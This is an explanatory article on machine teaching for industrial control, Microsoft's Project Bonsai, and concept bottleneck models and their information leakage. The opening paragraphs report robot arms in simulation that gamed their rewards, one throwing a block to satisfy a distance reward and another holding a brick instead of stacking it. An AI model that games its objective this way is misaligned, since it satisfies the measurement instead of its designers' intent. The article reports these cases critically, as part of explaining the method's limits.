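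These skills are also easier to check against their names than many visual concepts are. "Lift" succeeds only if the block reaches a certain height, which a simulator can measure exactly. But a policy can satisfy a measurement in a way its designer didn't want. *Teaching intelligence*, Anderson's white paper for Microsoft, describes a later attempt to teach a JACO arm to stack blocks. The arm kept folding in on itself, so a researcher rewarded distance between the block and the arm's shoulder and penalised bringing them close together. The arm learned to wind up, despite the penalty, and throw the block.

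DeepMind's team had a similar problem when one version of its arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it. Letting go would have ended the reward for grasping before the arm received the reward for stacking. A log entry reading "Stack" would have correctly named the skill in use but not shown that the arm was just holding the brick.

### Gaps, joins and frozen skills

Gudimella and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their method. The skills have to cover every situation the machine will meet. If the block rolls somewhere no skill can handle, the selector has nothing useful to choose. The planner in the four rooms had the same problem when its goal lay away from the exits. They said they had designed a selector that could learn new behaviour to fill such gaps, but left the details for a later publication.

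Skills also have to fit together, because lifting starts from whatever position orienting leaves the hand in. If the orienting skill learns to stop with the fingers slightly tilted, but the lifting skill was trained only with straight fingers, the sequence can fail even though each skill passes its own test. The team therefore has to coordinate the end of one skill with the start of the next, which limits how far separate groups can work in parallel.

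The third drawback is that nobody tunes the whole system together. This matters in stacking because a grip that is good enough for lifting may be wrong for placing the block. Some of the rewards Popov and colleagues used produced grasps unsuitable for stacking. Training on the full task can correct such a grasp, since a failed stack lowers the reward for the whole sequence. In Bonsai's network, the lifting skill is already frozen by the time the full task is trained, so the selector can only choose when to use it. Gudimella and colleagues suggest training several concepts as one where joint tuning matters and separating them afterwards, but they didn't try it.

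### Inkling, Microsoft and the end of Project Bonsai

Bonsai wanted engineers to build such systems without writing learning algorithms, so it gave them Inkling, a programming language for describing what a machine should learn. According to VentureBeat, Bonsai's software combined the Inkling code with a simulation of the equipment and chose a training algorithm automatically. Bonsai called the trained controller a "brain".

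Microsoft's *Moab Tutorial 1* uses a device that balances a ball on a plate. The engineer writes a "drive" objective, which is for the controller to bring the ball within a chosen distance of the centre as soon as possible and keep it there. She doesn't have to write a formula like the one for orienting the hand. According to Microsoft, by 2021 engineers could also assemble skills by dragging blocks on a screen, and import models trained elsewhere as concepts.

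Microsoft agreed to buy Bonsai in June 2018. In its announcement, Microsoft (2018) wrote that the robot technique "performed 45 times faster" than DeepMind's, but that figure came from a count of samples for one selector, not a measurement of speed. SiliconANGLE (2018) then reported a speed record for training industrial robots, although the arm existed only in a simulator.

According to the same announcement, Siemens engineers with no AI expertise trained a model that calibrated a computer-controlled machine tool 30 times faster than the traditional approach. Siemens was not a neutral customer, because it had invested in Bonsai in 2017 in a funding round led by Microsoft's venture fund, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Acquires Startup Bonsai to Build Industrial AI Assets*.

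Anderson explains how the approach applies to a mine's rock crusher. Operators fill the crusher completely when the rocks are large and hard, which increases the crushing force, and fill it two-thirds to three-quarters full when the rocks are small and soft, which lets more material through. An expert can name these strategies "choke" and "regulate", and the system can learn each one separately and learn when to switch. The crusher suits a concept network better than the robot arm does in one respect, because the choice of strategy depends on changing conditions, so an operator would learn something from a record of it that she couldn't have guessed.

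Anderson also reports three uses by customers:

- PepsiCo used a controller in a pilot plant to adjust the machines that make Cheetos. Anderson says it earned certification as a "medium expert operator", but gives no figures for the quality of the product.
- SCG, a petrochemical company, taught a controller the two skills that its plant operators learn. The time needed to calibrate a simulation of the reactor fell from six months to two weeks.
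- Sberbank used a robot arm to lift heavy bags of coins out of deep carts, and it grasped them successfully 97% of the time.

These are Microsoft's accounts of its own product, and they include no independent measurements. They also don't compare the arm with a single policy trained on the same simulator, so readers can't tell from them how much the separate skills contributed. SCG's figure is for preparing a simulation, not for a gain in the plant's output.

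In February 2023, Microsoft laid off a team of about 100 people, reportedly known internally as Project Bonsai, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023). In October, OnMSFT's *Microsoft abruptly axes Metaverse project, triggers staff layoffs* (2023) reported that the company had discontinued Project Bonsai and its aircraft simulator, Project Airsim. Greener (2023), in *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects*, quotes a statement in which Microsoft said it was proud of the work's impact on customers and would keep investing in other AI projects. The closure is weak evidence against the method, because Microsoft cut a whole line of industrial products at once. However, customers who had built their controllers on the platform had to find another one.

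### Named steps inside large robot policies

Much of robotics has since moved towards large models that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements for many different tasks. Some of these models still divide a task into named steps. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a model that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not part of its training. The model first writes a short description of the next step, such as picking up a plate, and then generates the movements for it. One network does both, so the model has no separately trained skill for picking up plates.

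The company compared this model with several variants. The full model did best, even against a version in which a person chose the steps. The second-best version learned from descriptions of steps during training but did not write them out while acting, so much of the benefit came from learning about the steps and a smaller part from naming them during the task. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) kept the two levels in separate models, one that turned a person's request into short commands and one that carried them out. This arrangement followed complicated requests better than a single-level policy did. Both results come from Physical Intelligence and its collaborators, and neither tests Bonsai's design, in which engineers fix the list of skills in advance.

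These models avoid some of the drawbacks that Bonsai acknowledged. They can describe steps that nobody listed beforehand, and movements learned together are less likely to clash where one step meets the next. But the written steps are weaker evidence of what the robot is doing than Bonsai's log was. The part of π0.5 that generates movements receives the camera images as well as the description, so the images can affect the movements independently of the description. π0.5 could write that it is picking up the plate while reaching for the cup beside it.

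## Concept bottlenecks for knee x-rays and bird photographs

Koh and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models in 2020. In these models, unlike in π0.5, the input affects the answer only through a short list of named values. They compared the models with end-to-end models on knee x-rays and bird photographs.

### Two functions in a row

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, takes an input x, such as an x-ray, and outputs k numbers, one for each concept. The second, f, takes those k numbers and outputs the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In the knee model, k is 10, so g reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 values, to ten numbers before f computes a grade.

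Engineers can turn most end-to-end networks into a concept bottleneck model. They resize one layer to k units and, during training, penalise differences between each unit's output and the expert's label for its concept. Experts have to label concepts only in the training data, because the trained model predicts them from the image.

### Three ways to train the pair

Each training example contains an input x, the expert's concept values c and the correct answer y. Let L_Y measure how far a predicted answer is from y, and let L_C measure how far the predicted concepts are from c, added up over all k concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, each of which minimises a total over the training examples:

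- Independent: g minimises L_C(g(x), c), and f separately minimises L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the experts' concept values, although in use it will receive predicted ones.
- Sequential: g learns in the same way and then stays fixed, while f minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y). Here f learns from predicted values and can adapt to their errors.
- Joint: f and g learn together by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c).

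The weight λ sets how much a concept error counts relative to an answer error. Suppose a small change to g would reduce the answer loss by 0.05 but increase the concept loss by 0.2. If λ is 1, the total loss rises by 0.15, so training avoids the change. If λ is 0.01, the total loss falls by 0.048, so training makes the change even though the concept predictions get worse.

As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the result is an end-to-end model. It still has a layer of k numbers, but they need not correspond to bone spurs or any other specified concept. As λ grows without limit, concept accuracy takes priority, and joint training becomes equivalent to sequential training.

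### The x-rays, the birds and their labels

The x-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The dataset has 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, and each data point is one knee at one visit. The team trained on 21,340 of them and tested on 11,320 from other patients. They merged the two lowest Kellgren–Lawrence grades, which left a scale from 0 to 3.

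Radiologists had recorded 18 features of these knees. Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and the model could not learn to predict them well. The ten that remained were joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee, and bone spurs and sclerosis (abnormally dense bone) on each side of the thigh bone and shin bone. A radiologist using the model would therefore have no value for cysts to inspect or correct.

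The bird photographs came from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 pictures of 200 species. Crowd workers who were not bird experts had marked 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. To reduce this noise, the team took a majority vote within each species and gave every photograph of that species the same attributes, so a crow photographed from the front has the same tail labels as one photographed from behind. They then kept the 112 attributes that applied to at least ten species.

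### Accuracy against an end-to-end model

The knee error below is a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared miss, so 0.418 corresponds to a typical miss of about four-tenths of a grade. The bird error is the share of photographs that the model assigned to the wrong species.

| Model | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
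| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 0.175 |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and two of the three versions did slightly better than the end-to-end model. On the birds, the end-to-end model misidentified 17.5% of the photographs, the joint model 19.9%, and the independent and sequential models about 24%. Joint training closed most of the gap with the end-to-end model because it can adjust the concept values to improve the final prediction, but the values can then also carry information that the concepts' names don't cover.

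Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the concepts and the species side by side, without making the species depend on the concepts. It had the lowest bird error of all, 16.2%. Learning the concepts therefore helped the network recognise species, and accuracy fell only when a network had to predict species from the concepts alone. But nobody can correct the side-by-side network through its concepts, since changing its value for wing colour doesn't affect the species it predicts.

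### Fewer x-rays and unfamiliar backgrounds

The sequential model matched an end-to-end model trained on all the x-rays while using only about a quarter of them, roughly 5,300 instead of 21,340. But each of those images needs ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the sequential model needs about 59,000 labels in total, compared with 21,340 for the end-to-end model. Koh and colleagues argue that this can still be worthwhile, because a doctor who is already looking at an image can add labels with little extra effort, while a new image may require an invasive or expensive procedure. There was no comparable saving for the bird photographs, where the joint model was only slightly more accurate than the end-to-end model when data were scarce.

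The team also tested the models on images where the background no longer predicted the species. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places, using one type of place for each species in the training images. They shuffled the places in the test images, so a species that had always appeared against the sky might now appear on a grassy plain. The end-to-end model had an error of 0.627, while the joint and independent bottlenecks both had an error of 0.482.

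The difference makes sense because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the training images show black wings against many backgrounds. During training, the background predicted the species perfectly but predicted wing colour much less well. The joint model was only partly protected and still made well over twice as many errors as it did on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every set of concepts to have the same effect. If each species had an attribute of its own, the background would predict that attribute as well as it predicts the species.

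### Correcting a concept on an x-ray

Suppose that g examines a badly worn knee and outputs 1 for narrowing on the inner side, on a scale from 0 to 3, along with reasonable values for the other nine concepts. From these ten numbers f computes a grade of 1.9. A radiologist sees that the gap has almost closed and replaces the 1 with a 3. The other nine values stay as they were, f runs again on the ten numbers, and the grade rises to 2.8. (The numbers are invented, but Koh and colleagues show real cases in which correcting one concept put the grade right.)

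The knee model's f is a small neural network, so the radiologist can't work out the new grade by hand the way she could with the addition rule in the introduction. But she can try different values and see how the grade changes.

An oracle, a procedure that looked up the true concept values in the dataset, supplied the corrections, and no radiologists took part in the experiment. The team used separate validation data to find which concepts improved the grade most when corrected, and corrected those first. Correcting two concepts reduced the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

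The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any corrections but the most accurate once the oracle had replaced all ten values, because its f had been trained on true values. In a sequential model, f may have learned to compensate for g's consistent errors. For example, if g tends to score spurs too low, f may learn to treat a 1 as a 2. When someone then enters a correct 2, f treats the spur as larger than it is.

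Corrections can also make the answer worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ set to 0.01, replacing its concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error. The concept loss had so little weight that the model's concept values had moved away from their labels, and f had learned to use those values. Corrections did not make the joint bird model, which used the same λ, more accurate, although they did help the independent and sequential bird models.

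Concept accuracy did not reliably predict how well corrections would work. When the researchers replaced f in the knee models with a single linear layer, task and concept accuracy before correction were similar, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why. Anyone who intends to let users correct a model therefore has to test corrections directly.

The joint bird model may have failed to benefit from corrections partly because of how the team entered them. In the joint and sequential versions, f receives raw scores that can take any value, so the team had to convert a correction such as "yes" for a red wing into a score. They used the 95th percentile of that concept's scores in the training data for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained a joint model whose f received probabilities instead, corrections improved its accuracy, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199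 to 0.224.

A clinic or a birdwatcher should expect smaller gains than these, because the oracle never misreads an image. For the birds, it supplied the typical attributes of the correct species, though only for parts visible in the photograph. For the knees, radiologists had assessed only joint-space narrowing if neither of a patient's knees had ever reached grade 2 on the original scale, and the researchers filled in zeros for everything else. Some of the "true" values therefore depended on the grades that the model was supposed to predict, so correcting a concept with them could reveal part of the grade.

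### When a bottleneck should reduce error

To understand how a bottleneck could outperform an end-to-end model, Koh and colleagues analysed a much simpler case. The input is d normally distributed numbers. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise with variance sC, and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus random noise with variance sY. No model can predict this noise. A trained model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor.

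As the number of training examples n grows without limit, the excess error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of an end-to-end model, is at most:

((k/d)sY + sC) / (sY + sC)

The formula reflects how many weights each type of noise can distort. The end-to-end model estimates d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(sY + sC)/n. In the bottleneck, learning the concepts from the input contributes about d·sC/n, and learning the answer from the concepts contributes at most k·sY/n. Dividing the bottleneck's total by the end-to-end figure gives the bound.

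With k = 10, d = 1,000, sY = 1 and sC = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. Swapping the two variances (sY = 0.1 and sC = 1) raises the bound to (0.001 + 1)/1.1, or about 0.91, which leaves little guaranteed advantage.

Both cases reduce 1,000 inputs to ten concepts, but the bottleneck helps only if the concepts are also less noisy than the answer. In the first case, most of the noise is in the answer, and with the bottleneck it distorts ten weights instead of 1,000. In the second, most of the noise is in the concepts, which the bottleneck model has to learn from all 1,000 inputs, just as the end-to-end model has to learn the answer.

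Cutting the excess error to a tenth cuts the total error by a smaller proportion, because the unpredictable noise remains. In the first case, with 100,000 examples, the bottleneck's mean squared error is about 1.10 and the end-to-end model's is about 1.11. With 2,000 examples, and a set of that size for each of the bottleneck's two steps, the formulas behind the bound give about 1.2 and 2.2. The advantage matters most when data are scarce, which fits the result on the x-rays.

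The bound can't explain the loss on the birds. It is never greater than 1 when there are fewer concepts than numbers in the input, so in this setting the bottleneck always does at least as well in the long run. That follows from the assumption that everything in the input relevant to the answer passes through the concepts. A bird's posture or proportions may help to identify its species without changing any of the 112 attributes, and a model that predicts only from those attributes can't use them.

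### Concepts built in or recovered afterwards

Koh and colleagues also tried a post-hoc alternative, using linear probes to look for the concepts inside an end-to-end model. A probe leaves the trained network unchanged and learns which weighted sum of the network's internal values best predicts an expert's label, such as the size of a bone spur.

The probes were less accurate than the bottlenecks. On the knees, their average concept error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the independent and sequential bottlenecks. On the birds, they got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottlenecks. Some advantage was to be expected, since the bottlenecks' units were trained to predict exactly these labels. Even an accurate probe would show only that the network contains information about spurs, not that it uses that information for the grade. Testing this would require changing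 the network's assessment of the spurs and nothing else, and Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to do that.

These results support Rudin, who argues that for high-stakes decisions people should build an interpretable model from the start. She expects such models to exist because a finite dataset usually allows many models to predict about equally well. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes at least one that people can understand. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts to estimate the risk of re-arrest. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from a Florida county. The simpler model also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one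 error.

For images, where Rudin is less confident, she points to a network that compares parts of a bird photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the black boxes its designers derived it from. However, it has no named concepts, so a birdwatcher can see that two throats match but has to guess whether they match in colour or pattern. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more expertise and computation to build, but thinks a flawed decision about someone's health or liberty is worse than the extra effort. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) presents the opposing case that many breakthroughs in vision, speech and language came from large models with too many learned parameters for people to follow.

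Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgment, yet people rely on those explanations anyway. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists looking for lung lesions with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they could also see which regions of the x-ray had influenced the system. They were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other experiments explanations made people trust a system too much or made the human-AI team less accurate.

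The lung result may not carry over to knees. Rudin objects that maps of influential regions show where in an image a network gets its information but not how it uses that information. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. A map that locates a lung lesion gives a radiologist a large part of what she needs, but every knee grade depends on the joint, so she learns very little from a map that highlights the joint.

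*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) challenges the claim that nobody can intervene on an ordinary network. It describes how to apply concept corrections to a black box and how to fine-tune the black box to respond to them better. The fine-tuned networks gained about as much from corrections as concept bottlenecks did, and sometimes more. They also did better when the list of concepts was incomplete, probably because they could still use information that the list omitted. But the concept bottlenecks predicted the concepts more accurately, and the fine-tuned networks are not purely post-hoc cases, because the concepts shaped their training.

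### The accuracy gap in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Hatherley and colleagues still listed the lower accuracy of some transparent models among the technical problems of medical AI. A year later the gap ranged from negligible to large. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared bottlenecks with simple classifiers that received the same features from a pretrained image network but were free to ignore concepts:

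| Images | Source of features | Bottleneck accuracy | Direct classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places365 (scenes) | ResNet-50 | 35.44% | 47.33% |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | ResNet-50 | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| ImageNet100 (objects) | Perception Encoder | 96.14% | 96.56% |

The last row also used a different vision-language model. This model scores how well a phrase fits an image, and the scores serve as the concept values for training. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet100, a better vision-language model alone raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 90.12%, only 1.2 points below the direct classifier.

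In these three comparisons, the language model GPT-3 proposed the concepts and the vision-language model scored the images against them, so no expert named or labelled the concepts. This avoids the expense of labelling but loses much of the expert knowledge that machine teaching was meant to contribute.

High accuracy may also have nothing to do with the concepts. Tapli and colleagues found that some popular designs scored above 85% on ImageNet100 even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. In these designs both g and f are linear, and two linear steps are equivalent to one, just as doubling a number and then tripling it multiplies it by six. The model can therefore classify images as if the concept layer weren't there. When they added a nonlinear step to g, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy by about 25 points.

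Researchers are still developing systems that measure the findings in a knee x-ray separately before grading it. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) measures joint-space narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis independently, then combines them into a Kellgren–Lawrence grade. One version reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.84, a measure of agreement that penalises large errors more than small ones and equals 1 when every grade matches. This figure doesn't show whether separating the findings reduces accuracy, because that requires a comparison with an end-to-end model on the same x-rays.

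The bird results now look less favourable to concept bottlenecks than they did in 2020. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers only the attributes that crowd workers had marked for each individual photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds correctly, while a joint bottleneck working from the images reached about 73%. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because a single worker labelled each photograph and made mistakes, and a network may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label misses. Even so, these two factors would have to account for a gap of about 35 percentage points.

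The species-wide labels suggest another explanation. They match the labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model that output exactly what the workers saw would score about 82% against them. Koh and colleagues' bottlenecks scored about 97%. A network can score that high by recognising the species and then outputting that species' usual attributes, including the colour of legs hidden behind a branch.

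## When a concept's value carries hidden information

A concept's value can carry information that the concept's name doesn't describe. Researchers call this leakage. If the final component uses the extra information, the list of concepts no longer explains the answer, even when every concept on it is correct.

### Two birds with red wings

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish male northern cardinals from male summer tanagers using a single concept, "red wing". Both birds have red wings, so the expert labels every photograph 1, but the network outputs 0.8 for cardinals and 0.6 for tanagers. The final layer computes 10 × (red wing) − 7 and predicts "cardinal" if the result is above zero. The result is 1 for cardinals and −1 for tanagers, so the model identifies every bird correctly even though having red wings doesn't distinguish the two species.

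Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the hidden information, because 0.8 and 0.6 both count as a correct "yes". Interventions also go wrong. A birdwatcher who looks at a tanager, sees the 0.6 and knows that the wing is definitely red will change the value to 1. Although her correction is accurate, it raises the result to 3, and the model, which had correctly predicted "tanager", now predicts "cardinal".

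Values such as 0.8 and 0.6 are "soft". A threshold at 0.5 makes them "hard" by turning everything above it into 1 and everything below it into 0. Both birds then get a 1, which removes the hidden difference, but the model can no longer tell them apart. If half the birds are cardinals, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The threshold also discards information about uncertainty, since a wing in deep shade that scored 0.52 and one in full sun that scored 0.99 both become 1.

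### Knee models with a single concept

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the knee models of Koh and colleagues for leakage. They trained each model with only one of the ten concepts, repeating this for every concept, and compared the results with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the radiologists' own value for that concept. A single concept is a fairly weak predictor of the grade, so a model that relies only on that concept's value should do about as badly as the oracle.

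| Model | Grade error with one concept | Grade error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model predicted the grade almost as accurately with one concept as with all ten. With that one concept, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the oracle, so the concept's value must have carried information about the grade that the concept itself does not contain. The sequential and independent models' errors stayed close to the oracle's, which is consistent with how they are trained, since their concept predictors are not rewarded for getting the grade right.

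The team also checked which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. They used Integrated Gradients, which compares the photograph with a baseline, here random noise, and maps how much each pixel is estimated to have contributed to the concept's value. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in independent models too, so separate training does not ensure that a concept depends on the relevant part of the image. The species-wide labels may be the cause. But the published evidence is a small set of example maps, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing methods of this kind may not suit concept bottlenecks.

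### Odd and even digits

Leakage can also occur without joint training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using images of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was now 0 for every image, so a model that used only those values would be right half the time.

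Training was sequential, so the concept predictor learned without reference to odd and even. The final component still reached 69% accuracy using the predicted probabilities.

The concept predictor was trained without any 4s, so its output could not measure resemblance to one. It had learned to output a value near 0 for every image. But it calculated that value from the pixels, so the result might be 0.001 for one shape and 0.003 for another, and the final component learned which small differences went with odd digits. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test, with 67.3% accuracy using soft values and 50.5% after applying a threshold, about what guessing would achieve.

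A threshold works less well when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues also cut the space of possible images with random planes and treated "on this side of the plane" as a concept. These concepts mean nothing to anyone. The researchers then predicted odd or even for the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7:

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard values | Accuracy with soft values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
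| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that worked directly from the pixels reached 99%. Each yes-or-no value locates an image a little more precisely, and a hundred of them locate it well enough to guess the answer most of the time. In a medical example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a doctor can't conclude that tremors and Parkinson's disease are associated in the data just because the predicted probability of worse tremors is a good indicator of the disease.

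### Leakage in bits

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, usually in bits. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses it to set out two forms of leakage. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ its predicted value and Y the answer:

- Task leakage: I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)
- Inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉ; C′) > I(C; C′), where C′ is the true value of a different concept

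The true value of "red wing" in the opening example is always 1, so it gives 0 bits about the species. If half the birds are cardinals, the predicted value gives 1 bit, enough to distinguish two equally likely species. Cardinals have a crest and summer tanagers do not, so the predicted value also gives 1 bit about the concept "crest", while the true value gives none.

These comparisons can miss leakage when the concept predictor makes mistakes. Suppose that a predicted value loses 0.3 bits about the answer because the network misreads some wings, and gains 0.3 bits because it responds to crests. The two sides are then equal, although the value contains hidden information. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by measuring what the predicted value adds for someone who already knows the true one:

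I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses the same formula, with hard concept values as C.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real network. Makonnen and colleagues estimate them by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing how well each predicts the answer. They tested the method on artificial data with a known amount of leakage. The estimates mostly fell as the leakage decreased, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true values.

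### Why a narrow layer does not limit information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that ten numbers need not hold much less information than 262,000 pixels, despite the word "bottleneck". The layer limits how many numbers pass through, but not how much each number can contain. Training penalises a "red wing" value that fails to show whether the wing is red, but not one that also shows something else. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole photograph in its later decimal places.

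Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for the extra information. For a yes-or-no concept, training penalises the squared distance between the value and a target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to every value. The cardinal and the tanager would both have to score close to 3, and the noise would blur any small difference that remained. Corrections are also simpler to enter, because a "yes" is always entered as 3.

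To test this, the researchers left some attributes off the concept list and tried to recover them from the concept values. "Hidden information" below is the share of uncertainty about those attributes that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts explain. Shapes3D contains computer-generated pictures of solid shapes, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of objects and animals, and CUB contains the bird photographs described earlier.

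| Images | Measure | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Hidden information | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | Task accuracy | 100.0% | 100.0% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hidden information | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Task accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | Hidden information | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
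| CUB | Task accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |

The results for the ordinary bottleneck support the argument well. On Shapes3D, its concept values retained 20.6% of the information about the picture's orientation, even though orientation was irrelevant to the answer. All three penalties removed this information completely.

The remedy has a more mixed record. On Shapes3D, the weak penalty removed most of the hidden information, and the model still got every shape right. But the named concepts seem to support an accuracy of only about 30%, so the model must have been using the little hidden information that was left. On the real photographs, even the strong penalty left most of the hidden information in place. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it remains difficult when images vary a lot.

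Corrections worked better with the penalty. Correcting many concepts sometimes made the ordinary bottleneck less accurate, as in the tanager example. Models with weak and medium penalties gained the most from corrections, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On a set of animal photographs with very little leakage to begin with, all the methods performed about equally.

### Missing concepts and side channels

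Hidden information can help a final component most when the list of concepts is incomplete. Mahinpei and colleagues show this with three independent numbers, x, y and z, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The answer is "yes" if at least two of them are positive, but the model has concepts only for x and y. Half the time x and y have the same sign, which determines the answer. The other half of the time the answer depends on z, so the model can do no better than chance. Its accuracy should therefore be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%, which matches the result for a network that received the true values of the two concepts.

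A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts exceeded 90%. Its values for x and y contained information about z, and each predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so a useless score has an AUC of 0.5.

The researchers then gave the model a third, unlabelled value, hoping it would capture z and keep information about z out of the values for x and y. It did not do so reliably, and both values still carried that information. Making the concept values uncorrelated did not work either. In a separate test on digits, the researchers could still predict each concept from parts of the model that were supposed to represent a different one.

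Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, also identify an insufficient set of concepts as a cause of the problem. One of their remedies combines hard concepts, which carry less hidden information, with a side channel that passes the missing information to the final component. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), the side channel can improve accuracy but sacrifices interpretability and the ability to intervene.

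Suppose the final layer computes 2 × (crest) + 6 × (side channel) − 4 and outputs "cardinal" if the result is above zero. For a typical cardinal, both values are 1 and the result is 4. If a birdwatcher changes "crest" to 0, the result is 2, so the output is still "cardinal".

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but opposes trying to remove all of it. Experts can seldom list everything that matters, so a model confined to their list will often be too inaccurate to use. The alternative is "benign leakage", which must meet two conditions. First, the concept layer must carry the information about the label Y that the named concepts C leave out. This means I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where X is the input and R is everything in the layer apart from the concept values. Second, the information about each named concept must sit in the part of the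 layer that a correction changes.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second calculation to training that replaces all the predicted concepts with the true ones and penalises any remaining error in the answer. The easiest way for the network to reduce this error is to read each concept from the value that the replacement changes and keep other useful information elsewhere.

The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A "hybrid" model added a very large side channel of 500 unlabelled values to the 22 named ones. Large hybrids given ordinary joint training barely responded to corrections, but with the added calculation, corrections improved the answers. Before any corrections, the hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well.

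The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model's final layer, and the two lists shared 4.31 inputs on average. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the added calculation shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

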